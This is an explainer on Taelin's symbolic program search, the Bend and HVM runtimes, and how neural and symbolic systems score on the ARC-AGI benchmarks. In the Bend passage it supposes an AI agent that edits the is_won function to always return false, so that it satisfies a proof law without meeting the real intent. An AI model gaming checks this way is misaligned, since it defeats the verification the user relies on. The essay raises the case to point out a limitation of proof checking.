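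HigherOrderCO also built a new runtime, *HVM4*, whose users are "here before launch", according to its project page. In the 2024 experiment, Taelin had to write the collapse as part of the search program. HVM4 can do it automatically, so given {1,2} + 10, it prints 11 and 12. Users can also limit the number of results, which is useful when a superposition contains infinitely many. These features would help anyone building a synthesizer, but the project page describes only a runtime and gives no results for program search.

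Meanwhile, Taelin was using language models to write code. In June 2025 he published a session in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked on Bend2, a new version of the company's language, and added a more convenient way to define data types.

The relaunched Bend is described on its website as a language that "blocks AI mistakes via proof", for a future in which people no longer write or read code. The user declares rules in a file of "laws", an AI agent writes the program and a proof that it obeys them, and Bend checks the proof. According to the site, checking takes a second at most, while Lean and Rocq, a similar proof checker, can take minutes on a mid-sized project. By the site's figures, programs run nearly as fast as C on one processor core, and up to a hundred times faster on sixteen cores or a graphics card.

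The main example is a game with a law that no sequence of moves can win. The user asks Claude to make the board wrap around, so that a player leaving one side comes back on the other. This change makes the game winnable, and without the law it goes live. The law makes Bend reject the change until the AI adds a wall and proves that winning is still impossible.

The site's conclusion that "merging a bug is mathematically impossible" is true only of bugs that break a stated law. The law in the example requires the function is_won to return "false" after every sequence of moves. If the AI is allowed to edit that function, it can satisfy the law by making is_won always return "false", even on a board that a player would recognise as won. The user still has to state the right laws and protect the definitions those laws depend on.

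Bend's core is an affine dependent type theory, so types can express theorems and a variable can occur at most once. A law is a type and its proof is a program of that type, so a synthesizer like SupGen could in principle search for the proof. Under the site's instructions, an AI agent does this instead, so a neural network proposes the proof and a symbolic program checks it. The site does not mention SupGen, but a language's home page is weak evidence about its makers' other research, and Taelin's memo had committed the company to symbolic AI until the end of 2026.

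## What the ARC-AGI benchmarks say about symbolic search

Taelin chose the tasks for his own demonstrations. The ARC-AGI benchmarks come from François Chollet, who published the first in 2019 to test how efficiently an AI system can learn something new. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change that follows a hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. People see coloured squares, but a language model usually gets the puzzle as lists of numbers, as *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) illustrates. A very small puzzle might look like this, with 0 for an empty square and a slash between rows:

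| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 0 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 0 3 |
| Example 2 | 0 4 0 / 0 0 0 / 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 1 4 0 |
| Test | 0 0 6 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

Every coloured square falls to the bottom of its column, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 6. Real puzzles have larger grids and more varied rules, but they rely only on ideas that almost everyone has, such as movement and counting. No two puzzles share a rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and a handful of examples is too few to train an ordinary neural network.

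*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) explains how the second version, ARC-AGI-2, made the puzzles harder for machines in 2025. Its designers removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve, and most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules. In the example above, a second rule might give all the fallen squares the colour of the leftmost one. Combining rules takes a longer program, so a search must check far more candidates. Presumably the designers could remove only puzzles that the searches of the time could solve, so a much more efficient search might still do well.

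ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a set of allowed actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people playing for the first time.

### Taelin's link to ARC

In the August 2024 post, Taelin called discrete program search "one of the top solutions to ARC-AGI", and said that the benchmark resists memorization and that language models struggle with it. Both statements were fair at the time. In a talk with Mike Knoop that October, Chollet said that brute-force program search had won the first contest in 2020 with 19%, and that refined versions now reached 36%. According to Knoop, a combination of the 2020 entries could solve nearly half the puzzles. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21%, and GPT-3 had scored zero. But the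 leading entries, at 40 to 50%, already combined language models with search.

All these scores are for the first version of the benchmark. They are weak evidence of how brute-force search would do on the second version, which leaves out the puzzles it was good at.

Neither Taelin's post nor the comments under it give an ARC score for HVM. To attempt ARC, SupGen would need a language for describing changes to grids, and such a language would offer far more choices than the five blocks of the bit-string language.

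ARC would suit superposed search in one respect, because an answer grid has many squares on which a wrong program can fail early. In the first example above, the top-left square must change from 2 to 0, which rules out every program that leaves that square alone. But some rules, such as "keep only the largest shape", require a program to examine the whole grid before it can fill in the first square, so the search does much more work before it can reject anything. SupGen's restriction to linear programs would make such rules harder still, since the obvious program uses the grid twice, once to find the largest shape and again to draw it.

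### A solver without neural networks

The closest independent test of Taelin's position is AlexNot, which Case and Danger built to see how far AI could get on ARC without a neural network. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate programs, varies them and favours the ones that score best. It does not use HVM or enumerate programs in order.

The score measures how well a program compresses the examples. A good program stores them compactly because it can regenerate the "after" grids from the "before" grids, apart from any squares it gets wrong. AlexNot therefore penalises candidates for both errors and length. In the falling-squares puzzle, "drop every coloured square" is short and makes no errors. A program that lists all 18 squares of the two answers also makes no errors, but it is longer and doesn't help with the test grid.

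In Taelin's search, a candidate either passes or fails. AlexNot gives partial credit, which gives the search something like the slope that gradient descent follows, though it can point the wrong way. For example, a program that always returns an empty grid gets 14 of the 18 squares right without moving anything. Case and Danger therefore also guide the search with pattern-matchers for basic concepts, which play the role of intuition. AlexNot produces a range of human-readable programs, weighted by plausibility.

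AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, or 16 of its 120 puzzles. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, lists the top three entries in its 2025 contest at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%. Case and Danger describe AlexNot's result as on par with these entries, though its score is level only with third place. But the contest entries cost about 20 cents per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much as AlexNot.

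The contest scores also come from private puzzles, which entrants never see. Anyone can study the public ones, so a designer may choose heuristics that suit them, even unintentionally. This is a particular risk for a system that relies on built-in heuristics. But the method is useful beyond grid puzzles. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to recover differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements, and it rediscovered real equations from physics, the life sciences and business.

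AlexNot also helped on hidden puzzles. It processes all 240 of them in under five minutes on the hardware of Kaggle, which hosts the contest. This left Case and Danger time to also run NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. The two systems together scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, compared with NVARC's winning score of 24.03%. The higher score suggests that AlexNot solved some puzzles NVARC could not, but the exact gain is uncertain because the two scores may come from different sets of hidden puzzles.

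Neural systems can be cheap too. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot scored nearly twice as high on ARC-AGI-2, and the cost of its 120-puzzle run works out to less than half a cent.

AlexNot supports Taelin's claim that a program search without neural networks can solve unfamiliar problems at very low cost. It does not test his explanation of how to make the search efficient, because AlexNot steers towards promising programs, whereas HVM is supposed to save work by sharing it between all the candidate programs. Case and Danger also do not draw Taelin's conclusion. They write that "we do not think our field should return to pure-symbolic AI", and present AlexNot as a proof of concept for systems that combine symbolic and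 neural methods.

### Search guided by neural networks

Knoop and Chollet had argued for such a combination since 2024. Chollet thinks as highly of program search as Taelin does, and correctly predicted that it would win the 2020 contest. But when the number of candidate programs explodes, Taelin wants to keep them all and reduce the computation needed to test each one, while Knoop and Chollet want a neural network to pick out the few worth testing, much as a chess player uses intuition to choose a few moves to calculate.

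If a network guides the search by narrowing each of fifteen places in a program from five choices to two, the number of candidates falls from about 31 billion to 32,768. But the network may discard the right choice. If it keeps the right one 95% of the time, independently at each place, the solution remains among the candidates only 46% of the time. Taelin's exhaustive search can't lose a solution this way, although it may take far too long to reach it. In principle, a network could choose what goes into a superposition and HVM could then test it, but Taelin's insistence on a purely symbolic system rules this out.

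Chollet suggested two ways for a network to help with ARC. One is to learn a map of possible programs and use it to direct the search. The other is to learn a map of grids, where similar grids are close together. The system would draw a line on this map from the "before" grid to the "after" grid and read off the grids along the way. In the falling squares example, those grids might show the squares partway down. The search would then need to find only the short program for each step.

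A simpler kind of guidance already worked in 2024, when Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, checked them against the examples and scored 43%. The score rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of programs doubled. Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

Later results for guided search are mixed. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) uses a neural guide to search for programs that manipulate objects. The method solved 13.5% of the first benchmark's training puzzles but only 3.5% of its evaluation puzzles, far below what brute-force search had achieved years earlier. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis reports a score of 1.67% on ARC-AGI-2 after three months of work with Lewis Hemens on language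 models that write programs.

Part of the difficulty may be expressing the rules as code. Berman explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that evolving Python programs stopped working well on ARC-AGI-2, so he evolved plain English instructions instead. The language model Grok-4 wrote 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. If none was perfect, it revised the best five and combined their ideas into five more. A program has to define a phrase like "the main shape", which English instructions can leave for a model to interpret. Any purely symbolic search, including Taelin's, has to find that definition or have it built in.

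Imbue (2026), an AI company, had more success with evolution. Its system uses a language model to generate and improve solutions. The open model Kimi K2.5 scored 12.1% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on its own and 34.0% with Imbue's system, at a cost of $2.67 per puzzle. On the same test, Imbue's system scored about two and a half times as high as AlexNot but cost about 76,000 times as much.

### How far language models have come

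The premise that language models struggle on ARC began to fail within months of Taelin's post. *ARC-AGI-2*, the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark's second version, reports that the winning eligible entry in the 2024 contest scored 53.5% on the first version, and that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model did remarkably well on it soon afterwards. In October 2024, Knoop had predicted that the solution would come from an outsider rather than a commercial lab training massive models.

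ARC-AGI-2 took longer to beat. The best contest score in 2025 was 24.03%, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and that three other teams also passed 85%. Their systems run offline, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the computing budget for such entries as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test, but does not describe Chen's method, so this result can't show whether symbolic or neural approaches work better. Chen's score is far above AlexNot's 13.33%. Even a small network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

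On ARC-AGI-3, general-purpose language models made most of their progress in a few months. The best score on the hidden games was 0.51% in March 2026. By December, with the standard test set-up, it was 81.2%:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
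| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not given |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The last column is for a set-up that also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the reasoning and condensing long histories tripled GPT-5.6's score. So some of the low early scores reflected the test set-up as well as the models' ability.

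These results are expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000. Letting the model think harder in the standard set-up mostly lowered the cost, because it needed fewer actions. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Cost is still the best argument for symbolic search on ARC, but AlexNot achieved its low cost on simpler puzzles and has no score on the games. Case and Danger offer only design sketches for extending it to the games.

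The premise of 2024 is therefore out of date, though Taelin's view that explicit programs are useful for unfamiliar problems has held up better. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra described each game as a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of play. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a system that makes this an explicit procedure. A language model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to the model itself. Some of the gain may not come from writing programs, given OpenAI's result, and Schema also replayed games with low scores at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The improvement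 is still strong evidence for the kind of combination Knoop and Chollet proposed, in which a neural network suggests programs and exact execution tests them.

ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version of ARC-AGI in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Taelin claimed in April 2024 that GPTs would never develop new science. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for over a century one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude. The proof is hard to reconcile with Taelin's claim, at least if mathematics counts as science and work shared with a person counts too.
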